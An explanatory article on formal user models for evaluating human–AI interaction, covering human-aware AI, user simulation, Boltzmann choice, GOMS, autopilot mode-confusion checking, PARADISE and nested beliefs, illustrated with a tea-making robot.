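# Can one formal model evaluate human–AI interaction, and what would it have to represent about users?

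## What does it mean to evaluate an interaction with a formal model of the user?

Human-aware AI is an approach to building AI systems in which designers reason explicitly about what users know, what they want, and what they think the system can do. The computer scientist Sarath Sreedharan set out the approach in a 2023 article in *AI Magazine* as one formal framework for understanding and evaluating human–AI interaction. Sreedharan's *Human-Aware AI* (2024), a short talk abstract under the same title, argues that current systems work poorly with people and that a major obstacle is the "inherent asymmetry between the AI system and its users". The system and its users know different things, differ in their ability to reason, and may describe the task in different terms.

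The idea predates the article. *Human-Modeling in Sequential Decision-Making* (Tulli, Vasileiou and Sreedharan, 2024) traces the term to earlier work on robots that infer the goals of the people around them. Kambhampati argued in *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems*, a presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, that designing agents that get along with people takes more than "simply adding user interfaces post facto".

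Researchers usually treat explanation, predictability and alignment with the user's intent as separate topics, each with its own measures. If one description of the user could define all three, someone could compute whether an interaction went well. Such a description is called a user model, and it must be explicit and precise enough to compute what the user would believe, choose or approve. It need not be a theory of the mind. Tulli and colleagues treat a "model" as a heuristic tool and make no claim about how people actually think.

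### Why testing the system alone is not enough

Suppose someone asks a household robot for tea. The robot fills a cup with cold water, drops in a cheap tea bag and brings it over. This is the best tea it can make, because it cannot handle a kettle or reach the shelf with the good tea bags.

The robot gets full marks for its planning and close to none for the tea, but we can't tell from either mark whether the interaction went well. A user who bought the robot yesterday and assumes it can boil water will take the cold cup for a malfunction. A user who knows about the kettle may have asked anyway, planning to heat the cup in the microwave. A third user wanted a cold brew and is delighted. The robot does exactly the same thing each time, so no test of the robot alone can tell these cases apart.

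Researchers have measured this problem in chatbots. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 people in the UK to work out what was wrong in a medical scenario and where to seek help. Most had help from a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind a chatbot. When given the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, worse than a control group who used whatever they would normally use at home.

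The transcripts show where information was lost. Depending on the model, a relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people left out details. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. People then left correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current chatbots. But a tester who pastes in the whole case will miss both kinds of loss with any model. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the untested stage in which patients turn what they feel into a case they can describe.

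Testing the system and the user separately, then combining their scores, may not show how well they perform together. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) provides data to check this. It records how well people alone, two models alone, and people chatting with a model answered 396 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark. Alone, GPT-4o beat the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b by 25 percentage points. When people used the models, the lead fell to 9 points, or to 5 if people attempted the question themselves first.

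Across questions, a model's solo accuracy correlated with the joint accuracy at only about 0.45. If the two had been the same quantity, the correlation would have been at least 0.88 even with sampling noise. Adding the user's solo accuracy in a linear model raised the correlation to between 0.55 and 0.63. A better formula might raise it further, but neither solo score contains information about what a particular user would type to a particular system or do with the reply.

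### Evaluation as a calculation

One response is to run a study with real people every time. The formal alternative is to write the user down. Balog and Zhai, in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023), present the calculation in a very bare form, which Zhang and colleagues had worked out in 2017 for search engines. Let S be the system, U the user, T the task, and I one complete interaction, from the first move to the last. The user model, put together with the system and the task, yields a probability P(I | T, U, S) for every way the interaction could go. Each interaction brings the user some reward and costs the user some time or effort. The expected values are sums over all possible interactions:

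Expected reward = Σ P(I | T, U, S) × reward(I, T, U, S)

Expected cost = Σ P(I | T, U, S) × cost(I, T, U, S)

A scoring rule then turns these numbers into the evaluation's result, which can be a success rate, a quality score, or a ranking of systems.

In the cold tea example, with invented numbers, a user can either pour the cup away and start over (reward 0, six minutes) or microwave it (reward 5, two minutes). If the new owner pours it away with probability 0.7, the expected reward is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 and the expected time is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8 minutes. If we change only U, replacing the new owner with the owner who knows about the kettle, the probability of pouring it away falls to 0.1, the expected reward rises to 4.5, and the expected time falls to 2.4 minutes.

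The arithmetic is trivial, but it is hard to establish where the 0.7 comes from and who decides that a microwaved cup is worth 5. Evaluators can take the probabilities from a theory of behaviour, logs of past users, or a user simulator, which is a program that imitates a user. In *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI*, Balog and Zhai (2025) extend the scheme to interactive AI systems in general. They consider it a main advantage that evaluators have to make their assumptions about users explicit, since ordinary benchmarks also rely on such assumptions but leave them unstated.

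Proponents of human-aware AI also do not offer the calculation as a replacement for asking people. Tulli and colleagues, including Sreedharan, call studies with human subjects the most reliable way to find out whether a human-aware system works.

### Describing the task

The calculation needs a task model, which describes the possible states, the available actions, their effects, and the goals or rewards. The usual form is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (1996) defines an MDP by four parts: a set of states, each a full description of the situation at one moment; a set of actions; a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action; and a reward function, which assigns a number to taking an action in a state. The process is "Markov" because the next state depends only on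 the current state and action, not on earlier history.

A policy is a rule that specifies an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. An optimal policy has the highest expected total reward, often with later rewards counted slightly less. Some authors minimise costs instead of maximising rewards, which only flips the sign.

A minimal model of the tea task has to represent the water in the cup (none, cold or hot), the tea bag (none, poor or good) and whether the robot has served the tea. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 states. We can assign 10 points to serving good hot tea, 1 to serving poor cold tea and 0 to serving nothing.

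The model can be written in two versions. One describes the real robot, for which trying to use the kettle leaves the water cold and reaching for the top shelf produces no tea bag. The optimal policy is then to serve the cold, poor cup, for a total reward of 1. The other describes the robot as the new owner imagines it, able to use both the kettle and the shelf, and its optimal policy earns 10. The two versions have identical rewards and differ only in the transition function, so the robot's goal fully matches the owner's idea of good tea. An evaluator who concluded from the cold cup that the robot had the wrong goal would be mistaken.

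The owner's version is the user's model of the system, written M_h^R: what the user believes the system can do, knows and is trying to achieve. The model that actually drives the robot is M^R. (Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2022), in *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis*, distinguish six models of this general kind.)

### Describing imperfect choice

People do not follow optimal policies, and they do not expect machines to follow them perfectly either. The standard way to allow for this is noisily rational choice, also called Boltzmann rationality, which makes better options more likely without making them certain:

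P(behaviour) ∝ exp(−β × cost)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The probabilities come from computing the right-hand side for every option and dividing each result by the total, so that they sum to one. The parameter β sets how reliably the lower-cost option is chosen.

Suppose the new owner considers whether the robot will serve hot tea, at a cost of 1, or cold tea, at a cost of 3. The cost includes both the effort and how far the cup falls short. With β = 1, the two terms are exp(−1) ≈ 0.368 and exp(−3) ≈ 0.050, so the owner gives hot tea a probability of 0.368 / 0.418, or about 88%, and cold tea 12%. The split is 98 to 2 at β = 2, 73 to 27 at β = 0.5, and 50 to 50 at β = 0. As β grows without limit, the owner becomes certain that the robot will choose the lowest-cost behaviour. With two options, only the difference in cost matters, so adding 10 to both costs leaves the probabilities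 unchanged.

*A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) uses the formula to describe what a user expects of a machine. In this use, a low β can mean either that the user thinks the robot is erratic or that the user cannot tell apart two plans of nearly equal cost.

Other researchers apply the same formula to the user's choices. When developers train a language model on people's judgements about which of two answers is better, they usually assume that people pick the better answer with a Boltzmann probability. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) calls this the standard model and says that β is normally one fixed number for how noisy the feedback is overall.

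Jeon, Milli and Dragan derive this formula in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020). If we know only that a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by some average amount ε, the Boltzmann distribution is the probability distribution that fits this fact while adding the least further assumption (the one with maximum entropy). Its β falls as ε rises.

That is a decent argument for a default, but it is weaker as a description of people. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) urges researchers to look for alternatives, such as random-utility models, in which a person reliably picks the best option but the value of each option fluctuates. The Boltzmann formula also has a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that adding a third option doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of the first two. As a result, its predictions depend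 on how the modeler lists the options. If "hot tea" is split into pouring with the left hand and pouring with the right, each at cost 1, the total probability of hot tea rises from 88% to 94%, even though nothing about the robot or its owner has changed.

### What "single model" could mean

The claim that a single model can evaluate human–AI interaction might mean that one formal language, one set of user variables, or one final score is enough. These claims differ greatly in strength.

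The modest claim is that researchers can express every evaluation in one formal language, using task models, beliefs about task models, and probabilities of choice. Zahedi and colleagues allow task models to be MDPs, differential equations or symbolic planning languages, as long as one can derive decisions from them. This claim is hard to object to, but a language flexible enough to express any evaluation gives little reason to prefer one evaluation over another.

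A stronger claim is that the same set of user variables would serve for judging an explanation, a robot's movements and a medical chatbot. Models can share a language and still represent different facts about the user. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) builds a formal framework from whether the human's judgement, the AI's output and the final decision are each correct, with no variable for what the user believes about the AI. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a user by the function the user wants the AI to learn, the user's estimate of what the AI currently believes, and the utility that guides the user's feedback. That model can represent someone who gives unhelpful feedback because they have misjudged what the AI already knows, whereas the correctness framework can represent only that a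 judgement or decision was wrong.

Accepting one formal language does not commit anyone to a single final score. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues use one model of an observer's beliefs to derive separate measures of whether an agent's behaviour fits what the observer believes about the agent, whether it reveals the agent's goal, and whether the observer can predict the rest of it. Balog and Zhai likewise keep reward and cost separate, and note that an evaluator who needs a single measure can combine the two in many ways.

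The ranking of two systems can depend on how the evaluation combines reward and cost. Suppose one robot asks several questions and then brings exactly the right tea, for a reward of 10 at a cost of 6. Another brings a passable cup at once, for a reward of 6 at a cost of 3. The first robot scores higher if cost is subtracted from reward (4 to 3), but the second scores higher if reward is divided by cost (2 to about 1.7). An evaluator could settle the ranking for one user by adding to the user model how much time that user would trade for better tea, but another user may trade at a different rate.

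## Where has a formal user model been enough to evaluate a system?

The cold tea example used invented probabilities, but in a few fields engineers have described users well enough to calculate how an interaction would go, and could then check the result against real people. The oldest of these calculations concern routine keyboard work, and the best known of them contradicted what nearly everyone involved expected.

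### Adding up an expert's actions

In the early 1980s Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Allen Newell proposed a way to predict how long an experienced user will take to do a task, even before the system exists. Their theory, GOMS, describes the user by goals, operators (elementary actions such as pressing a key or reading a word), methods (practised sequences of operators) and selection rules for choosing between methods. In the simplest version, the keystroke-level model, the analyst lists the actions a task requires and adds up their times, as Kieras (1993) explains in *Using the Keystroke-Level Model to Estimate Execution Times*. If an average typist needs 0.28 seconds per keystroke, typing a four-digit code takes about 1.1 seconds.

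Gray, John and Atwood (1993), in *Project Ernestine*, tried GOMS on telephone operators, the people who answered when a caller in New England dialled 0. In one videotaped call, a customer asked to bill a call to a 14-digit card number. The operator's actions, with the waits for the machine, add up like this:

| Action | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Hear the beep that announces the call | 0.10 |
| Wait for the system (twice) | 2.73 |
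| Read the screen (three times) | 1.02 |
| Greet the customer | 1.57 |
| Listen to the customer | 6.28 |
| Press a function key (four times) | 1.28 |
| Key in the card number | 4.47 |
| Thank the customer | 0.36 |
| Total | 17.81 |

The real call lasted 13 seconds. Most of the timings came from the videotape of that call, so bad timings can't explain the error. The operator was typing while the customer was still talking, so a plain sum of the timings counts the overlap twice.

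Gray and colleagues therefore used a version of GOMS in which the hands, eyes, voice and mind can work in parallel. The analyst charts which actions have to wait for others and looks for the critical path. This is the chain of dependent actions that determines how long the call takes, so saving time on actions outside it doesn't shorten the call.

The telephone company, NYNEX, was thinking of buying new workstations that filled the screen 0.88 seconds faster and needed fewer keystrokes for most calls. Simply subtracting those savings from call times implied that calls would be 4.1 seconds shorter, saving $12.2 million a year. The critical-path models instead predicted that calls would take 0.63 seconds longer. In a four-month trial with 24 operators on each type of workstation, calls on the new one took 0.65 seconds longer, which would have cost the company almost $2 million a year. The modellers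 had made their prediction without using the trial data or watching an operator use the new workstation.

The models also provided an explanation. Many of the keystrokes that the new design removed had occurred while the operator was waiting for the customer anyway. In one kind of call, the new procedure removed two keystrokes from the beginning, where they hadn't lengthened the call, and added one at the end, where it did.

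The match between 0.63 and 0.65 slightly overstates the models' accuracy. The models underestimated the call time by about 4% on both workstations, and most of that error cancels in the difference. The predictions were much worse for individual types of call, with 8 of the 15 types off by more than 20%. But the models got the direction of the difference right for 12 of the 15, and NYNEX mainly cared about the average over all its calls. The comparison also leaves out the first month of the trial, which a model of expert performance can't predict because operators were still getting used to the new machine.

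These models represent the user's goals, actions, timings and some ability to do two things at once, but not the user's preferences or beliefs about the workstation. NYNEX supplied the value judgement: it valued each second of average call time at $3 million a year.

### Searching for surprises

Someone can operate a machine quickly and still misunderstand it. When an automated system behaves differently from what its operator expects, aviation researchers call this an automation surprise. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, looks for such surprises by writing down two state machines, which are lists of states with rules for how events lead from one to another. One describes the autopilot. The other describes what the pilot believes about the autopilot, so it is a small M_h^R. A program then runs both through every possible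 sequence of events, a method called model checking, and reports where the two don't match.

Rushby's example comes from a NASA study in flight simulators. A crew had permission to climb to 5,000 feet, and the captain armed the function that stops the climb at the chosen altitude. As the aircraft approached that altitude, the autopilot switched by itself to a levelling-off mode, which disarmed the function. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the climb rate. The adjustment cancelled the levelling-off, and nothing was left to stop the climb. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said, and the aircraft ended up at about 5,500 feet.

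Three autopilot states are enough to reproduce the problem. In an open climb, nothing will stop the climb. In the armed state, the aircraft will level off at the chosen altitude, and in the levelling-off state it is already doing so. The pilot's model needs only two states, "limit set" and "no limit".

| Event | Autopilot | Pilot's model |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Open climb | No limit |
| Pilot arms the limit | Armed | Limit set |
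| Aircraft nears the altitude | Levelling off | Limit set |
| Pilot changes the climb rate | Open climb | Limit set |

The two descriptions agree as long as the pilot believes there is a limit exactly when the autopilot is armed or levelling off. They agree in the first three rows, although the pilot's model ignores a change of state in the third. This does no harm yet, since a useful mental model is supposed to leave things out. The surprise comes in the last row, where the descriptions disagree. The program finds this row by trying every event from every pair of states it reaches, until a pair breaks the rule. The pilot, like the owner who believed in the robot's kettle, has the right goal in mind but the wrong transition function.

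The search took 0.24 seconds on Rushby's slightly fuller version. Leveson and Palmer had already found the same flaw by hand and suggested a repair. When Rushby ran the search on the repaired design, it found a new surprise that the repair had introduced. After Rushby corrected that one, the search found another.

The same method can evaluate a display. Degani and Heymann described an autopilot whose pilots could not predict what some of their actions would do. Rushby added a forgetful pilot, whose belief about the limit can flip at any moment, and then a light that shows whether the function is armed. In the corrected design, if the pilot checks the light before every action, none of those actions leads to a surprise.

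A model checker can prove that a confusing sequence exists, but it doesn't estimate how many pilots would encounter it. The same limit applies to later work on cars. Byrnes and Sturton (2019), in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, count 52 transitions with an ambiguous interface, where a driver could go wrong. Rushby also doesn't claim to know what any particular pilot believes. The mental model only has to be plausible, for instance because the training materials suggest it, and Rushby leaves open whether even the autopilot description matches the real aircraft. This is enough for finding design faults, but it would be a weak basis for declaring a system free of them, since a pilot with a different mental model might still be surprised.

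### Predicting whether people are satisfied

Neither approach can tell whether users liked the system. Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed in 1997 to predict this for spoken dialogue systems, such as a telephone service for train times. Their formula is a weighted sum:

Performance = α × N(κ) − Σ wᵢ × N(cᵢ)

κ measures task success, and each cᵢ is a cost, such as the length of the dialogue or the number of turns spent repairing misunderstandings. N puts these measures on a common scale by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. To set the weights α and wᵢ, the evaluator surveys users about their satisfaction and uses linear regression to find the weights that best reproduce their ratings.

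Task success is the agreement between an answer key and the details that system and user settled on, corrected for chance:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the share of details that match the key, and P(E) is the share that would be expected to match by chance. With 79.5% matching and 7.9% expected by chance, κ is 0.716 / 0.921, or about 0.78.

In the paper's illustration, α, the weight on accuracy, is 0.40 and the weight on repairs is 0.78. One method of correcting a misheard departure city gets the city right more often than average (+0.71) but takes more repair turns (+0.72), so it scores 0.40 × 0.71 − 0.78 × 0.72 = −0.28. A less accurate but much quicker method scores higher, at 0.45.

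The formula explains 92% of the variance in users' satisfaction ratings in that illustration, but the 16 users and their ratings are hypothetical. Walker, Passonneau and Boland, in *Quantitative and Qualitative Evaluation of Darpa Communicator Spoken Dialogue Systems*, later applied the method to 662 real dialogues with nine travel-planning systems and explained 37% of the variance. Adding measures of what the system was doing in each utterance, such as asking for a date or quoting a price, raised this to 42%. Oddly, longer system turns predicted higher satisfaction. The researchers suspected that the long turns were the ones that presented flights, but a test didn't support this.

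Even 37% would be useful if the weights carried over to the next system, because evaluators could then stop asking users for ratings. The 1997 paper warned against assuming this, and Hajdinjak and Mihelič give good reason for the warning in *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework*. In their two experiments with a weather information service, a hidden human interpreted users' speech. The human also managed the dialogue in the first experiment, while a program managed it in the second. The best formula explained 58% of the variance in the first experiment and 26% in the second, after the researchers had removed about a tenth of the data as outliers. The two formulas shared no predictors. If a new dialogue manager in one weather service can change what predicts satisfaction, a fixed set of weights for all services looks unlikely.

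The ratings also have problems. The usual survey adds up answers to eight questions, including whether the system was easy to understand and whether it worked the way the user expected. Hone and Graham objected that this sum means little unless all the questions measure the same thing. The questions probably don't, because a user who expected bad service and got it could truthfully give the system full marks for working as expected.

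Success and cost may also be the wrong measures for some conversations. Passonneau, Alvarado and colleagues, in *PARADISE-style Evaluation of a Human-Human Library Corpus*, found that the two predicted satisfaction poorly when people talked to human librarians. How often the speakers talked over each other during off-task chat was somewhat predictive, presumably because it reflects rapport.

### Search metrics as models of a reader

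Search engine researchers often use a user model without calling it one. To score a ranked list of results, they need to decide how much a useful result in fifth place is worth compared with one in first place. A natural choice is to weight each result by the chance that the user will read that far.

Rank-biased precision, which Alistair Moffat and Justin Zobel introduced in 2008, makes this explicit. The user reads the first result, then goes on to each next one with a fixed probability p. The user therefore reaches position i with probability p^(i−1), and reads 1/(1 − p) results on average. If rᵢ is 1 for a useful result and 0 for a useless one, the score is the expected number of useful results per result read:

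Score = (1 − p) × Σ rᵢ × p^(i−1)

Suppose list A has one useful result, in first place, and list B has two, in second and third place. For an impatient user with p = 0.5, A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.375. For a patient one with p = 0.8, A scores 0.2 and B scores 0.288. The lists haven't changed, but the better search engine is now the other one. (The switch comes at p ≈ 0.62, where p + p² = 1.)

Other common metrics assume different reading behavior. Precision at 10, the share of useful results among the first ten, fits someone who always reads exactly ten. Reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the position of the first useful result, fits someone who stops as soon as they find one. These models are crude, but evaluators can test them against search logs, which contain evidence of how far people read. The fixed p is an obvious weakness. Someone who wanted a phone number and found it at the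 top has no reason to continue, yet the formula gives that person the same chance of continuing as someone who has found nothing. Later metrics let the chance of stopping depend on what the user has already found.

### What open-ended conversation takes away

Project Ernestine worked so well because much of the operators' job was fixed in advance. Every call raised the same three questions: who pays, at what rate, and whether the connection is complete. The operators handled hundreds of calls a day and no longer had to work out how to handle each one. Gray and colleagues could also keep the customer's words the same in both versions of a call, because changing the workstation gave the customer no reason to say anything different.

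That last assumption fails for a chatbot because its replies are part of the conversation, so the same user would send different messages to a different system. An evaluator therefore can't feed a new chatbot the messages people wrote to an old one and expect the exchange to make sense. User simulators based on language models avoid this problem by writing each message anew, provided that they write what a person would have written.

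Training matters for users' beliefs as much as for their speed. Rushby could take a plausible mental model from the materials that pilots study and compare it with a corrected autopilot model that had only seven states. Most people who open a chatbot have studied no such materials. One may think that it remembers last week's conversation and another that it looks everything up, and there is no short list of modes to compare these beliefs with.

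PARADISE also requires an answer key for the user's goal. Even for train times, the key missed differences in quality because, as Walker and colleagues admit, suggesting an express earns no more credit under κ than suggesting a local train. There is no answer key for someone who asks a chatbot whether to change jobs, and that person may want something different by the end of the conversation. The medical scenarios of Bean and colleagues did have right answers, but people still left out details that the chatbot needed. A patient has to work out which symptoms are worth mentioning, whereas in a PARADISE experiment the evaluator decides which facts the caller must convey and provides them beforehand.

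## What must the model represent about the user?

A patient deciding which symptoms to mention to a chatbot relies on beliefs about the illness and about what information the chatbot needs. A user model has to represent these separately, because the patient can be right about one and wrong about the other. Zahedi and colleagues offer a way to do this. Earlier versions of human-aware AI treated the person as a passive observer trying to make sense of a robot, but theirs lets the person act too and gives each party a view of the whole task.

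### Who believes what about whom

In this notation, the superscript shows who or what a model describes, and the subscript shows who holds the model. H is the human, R is the robot or other AI system, and ∗ is the task. The subscript is omitted when a model describes its own holder.

| Symbol | What it describes | In the tea example |
|---|---|---|
| M∗ | The true task, including what both parties can do and want | The kettle works, but only the owner can lift it |
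| M_h^∗ | The user's view of the whole task | The robot will boil the water |
| M_r^∗ | The system's view of the whole task | Cold tea is the best available |
| M^H | The user's model of themselves | "I want good hot tea, and I can use a microwave" |
| M^R | The system's model of itself | No kettle, no top shelf |
| M_h^R | The user's model of the system | The robot can use the kettle and reach the shelf |
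| M_r^H | The system's model of the user | The owner wants tea of any kind |

Zahedi and colleagues give the number of models as six, both in their abstract and in a figure caption, but their text defines these seven. The count works if we leave out M∗, the truth about the task, which neither party knows. (The caption mentions M∗ as well, so this may not be what they meant.)

M_h^R and M_h^∗ both contain the owner's opinion of the robot, but M_h^R is what the owner thinks the robot believes about itself, while M_h^∗ includes what the owner thinks is true of it. Suppose the robot explains that it can't use the kettle. A trusting owner changes both models, but a sceptical owner who decides that the robot is mistaken about its own abilities changes only M_h^R. If an evaluator asks whether the robot thinks it can use the kettle, both owners will say no, but the sceptical owner may still give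 it the kettle to use. Most research assumes that the two models agree, and Zahedi and colleagues point out that this agreement depends on trust.

The scheme has no symbol for the evaluator. The evaluator's user model is an outside estimate of the three models the user holds: M^H, M_h^R and M_h^∗. It shouldn't simply copy M_r^H, the system's own model of the user, because the system would then be tested against its own assumptions. For example, a robot that assumes its owner will drink any tea would pass every test of the tea it makes.

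### Three ways to misdiagnose a bad cup of tea

Sreedharan's 2023 article describes asymmetries between user and system in knowledge, in inferential capability (the ability to draw conclusions from what one knows) and in vocabulary. In the talk abstract, Sreedharan compares the situation to the "double empathy problem", the theory that autistic and non-autistic people have trouble understanding each other partly because they communicate differently, so the trouble doesn't come from one side alone. An evaluator whose model leaves out one of the asymmetries will often blame a failure on the wrong thing.

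The model must represent what the user knows and believes. In Sreedharan's version of the tea example, the good tea bags are on a shelf next to the robot and the cheap ones are in the next room. The owner doesn't specify which to use, assuming that the robot will take the nearest. But the robot can't reach the shelf, so it fetches the cheap ones. An evaluator who ignores the owner's beliefs may well conclude that the robot has the wrong preferences. Changing its preferences wouldn't help, because the owner left out which tea to use after wrongly assuming that the robot could reach the shelf.

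Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, give an example from programming. Programmers use a file called .gitignore to list files they want to keep out of their shared code. Someone who believes a coding agent can't read the listed files may accidentally let it send sensitive data to an outside company. The agent might have followed every instruction, in which case comparing its actions with its instructions would not reveal the problem.

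People can also agree on all the facts and draw different conclusions. Sreedharan's robot can microwave a cup of water with a tea bag in it. Suppose the owner knows this and knows about the kettle, but sees the robot pour cold water over the tea bag, doesn't think ahead to the microwave, and stops the robot. A user model that contains only knowledge predicts no confusion here, so the evaluator will look for a missing fact and recommend that the robot explain its limits. The owner already knows those limits, and it would have helped if the robot had announced its next step instead.

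The same applies to the reasoning the user attributes to the system, which Tulli and colleagues count as part of M_h^R. An owner who thinks the robot plans poorly will see the cold water as a mistake. Noisily rational choice captures some of this, since a low β makes bad conclusions more likely. But it makes the worst errors the least likely, so it poorly describes someone who reliably fails to look two steps ahead, however serious the consequences.

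The owner and the robot may also have different vocabularies. Suppose the owner does ask for the good tea bags, and the robot can reach them but can't tell good tea from cheap, so it brings the cheap ones. No wording about quality would have worked with this robot, although the mistake looks like disobedience or a badly worded request. Users may also fail to understand the system, as when it explains its choice in terms of joint angles to someone who thinks in terms of cups and kettles. Even a word that both use, such as "hot", could mean above 40 °C to the robot and nearly boiling to the owner.

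### Wanting and expecting

All three asymmetries affect what the user expects, meaning what the user predicts. We can compute this by applying the user's reasoning to M_h^R. We can't compute what the user wants this way, so the model has to include preferences separately.

Suppose a robot's owner has forgotten ordering a packet of their favourite tea, which arrived this morning. The owner asks for tea, expects the usual, and gets the favourite. The owner wanted this but didn't foresee it, so an evaluator who scores agreement with expectations will mark it down. Another owner has learned that the robot always brings cold tea, but asks for tea anyway because both hands are full. This owner expects a cold cup and gets one, so the same evaluator will score it highly, even though the owner didn't want cold tea.

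Sreedharan distinguishes the behaviour a user expects from the outcome they expect. The new owner expects the robot to pick up the kettle, but the robot might drop it if it tried. Sreedharan therefore defines value alignment by outcomes, as a match between the result and what the user expected when giving the instruction. This definition works if people always want the result they expect from their instructions. The owner with full hands is an exception, so the definition must also include preferences.

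Sreedharan also has a rule for opportunities the user overlooked. The system should first point out the opportunity, and pursue it only if the user's expectations change. This would protect an owner who was saving the favourite tea for guests, but the system would have to ask before every pleasant surprise. An evaluator again needs to know the owner's preferences to judge whether the question was worth asking.

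### Doubt, attention and emotion

Zahedi and colleagues leave open what form each model takes. If M_h^R is a single description of the robot, it has no room for doubt, and doubt can matter a lot. Imagine two owners who both think that the robot can probably use the kettle, one with 55% confidence and the other with 95%. Both watch the robot go past the kettle. Suppose that a robot able to use the kettle would go past it 10% of the time, and a robot unable to use it would always do so. By Bayes' rule, the less confident owner now gives the robot's ability a probability of

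(0.55 × 0.1) / (0.55 × 0.1 + 0.45 × 1) ≈ 11%

and gets up to boil the water. The more confident owner still gives it 66%, and waits. A model that stored only each owner's best guess would treat them as the same person. The usual remedy is to replace the single description with a probability distribution over several.

Attention determines which beliefs a person uses. In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) asked people to teach a virtual learner a rule for sorting cards into two bins, such as red in one and blue in the other. A good teacher also shows cards that rule out competing rules, for instance rules about shape. The researchers assumed many teachers would keep placing red and blue cards, because people with limited attention focus on whatever most resembles the rule. They built this into the user model as a bias towards similar features, with a parameter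 for its strength. Without this bias in the model, an evaluator might conclude that these teachers don't understand the rule or don't care whether the learner does.

The model must also represent the effort an interaction demands of the user. The learner in this study could give two kinds of feedback, but it gave the second only when the teacher seemed mistaken, because constant feedback might have overloaded people. Similarly, Rushby's warning light helps only a pilot who looks at it. An evaluator who assumes that users read all the information they receive will therefore overrate a system that tells them everything.

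The case for including emotion is less clear. *Mind Modeling* (2026) argues that user models have to cover affect as well as preferences, and Tulli and colleagues found planning research that represents people's anxiety about future outcomes. Someone who was once badly scalded may tense up whenever the robot carries hot water, even though they believe it's safe and want the tea. We can represent this discomfort as one more cost, without a new kind of variable. That doesn't work if fear also changes what the person notices or believes. Such changes probably matter little when a robot is making tea, but a chatbot may be talking to someone who has just had a frightening diagnosis and takes in only half of what it writes.

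### How deep should the nesting go?

Beliefs about beliefs can nest forever, as in what the owner thinks the robot thinks the owner thinks. Zahedi and colleagues limit this nesting for two reasons. They say that people don't usually reason through many levels in practice, citing Wright and Leyton-Brown's *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013), and that most existing research also avoids such nesting. The second reason only describes what researchers have done so far.

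Wright and Leyton-Brown pooled ten sets of experiments in which two players each make one choice without seeing the other's. In the established model that best predicted these choices, level-0 players choose at random, level-1 players respond as if facing a level-0 opponent, and level-2 players respond as if facing a level-1 opponent, with Boltzmann noise in the responses. An estimated 32% of players were level 0, 42% level 1 and 26% level 2. Adding level-2 players to the model improved its predictions greatly. Adding level 3 helped much less, and higher levels added almost nothing.

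This favours shallow nesting, but perhaps one level deeper than M_h^R, because about a quarter of the players were at level 2, where a player already thinks about what the opponent expects. Strangers in a one-off game may also reason quite differently from someone who has used the same assistant for months.

Very deep nesting does seem to be beyond most people. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers the question of where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. If all four watched someone move the cake, and knew that the others were watching, a reader only needs to know where the cake went to answer correctly. The paper therefore uses questions in which every level depends on a different event. In a small pilot, people who couldn't reread the stories got 33.3% of these questions right overall, and only about 9% at the fourth and fifth levels.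 Four leading language models averaged 73.5% at the first level and 20% at the fourth.

The seven models have no symbol for what the user thinks the system believes about the user, although Zahedi and colleagues do list people who accommodate an AI system's beliefs as a gap in the research. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026), a review, considers one level enough for simple interactions and deeper nesting necessary for negotiation, deception and group work. One level may not be enough even for simple interactions, because people already think about what a system believes about them when they listen to music alone.

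In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) had 750 people listen to songs on a custom music player. They told some participants that the algorithm mainly learned from likes and dislikes, and others that it mainly learned from listening time. The first group used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as much as the second. Nearly half of the participants reported adapting their behaviour on real platforms, and some ignore songs they like to avoid getting too many similar ones.

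Cen and colleagues define a naive user as someone who chooses whatever has the highest immediate payoff. A strategic user maximises the total payoff over all future recommendations, based on a belief about how the algorithm works that may be wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that playing a guilty-pleasure song is worth 3 and skipping it is worth 0. The user believes that playing it will replace the next two songs, worth 1 each, with imitations worth −2 each. Playing it is then worth 3 − 4 = −1 in total and skipping it 0 + 2 = 2, so the user skips a song they like. An evaluator whose model leaves out strategic behaviour would record the skip as a dislike and credit the app for never playing the song again.

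A system can also use this level. Callaghan and colleagues' learner estimates what the teacher thinks the learner knows. If the estimate is too far from what the learner does know, it tells the teacher what it is still unsure about. In a study with 30 participants, teachers chose more informative cards for this learner than for one that made no such estimate.

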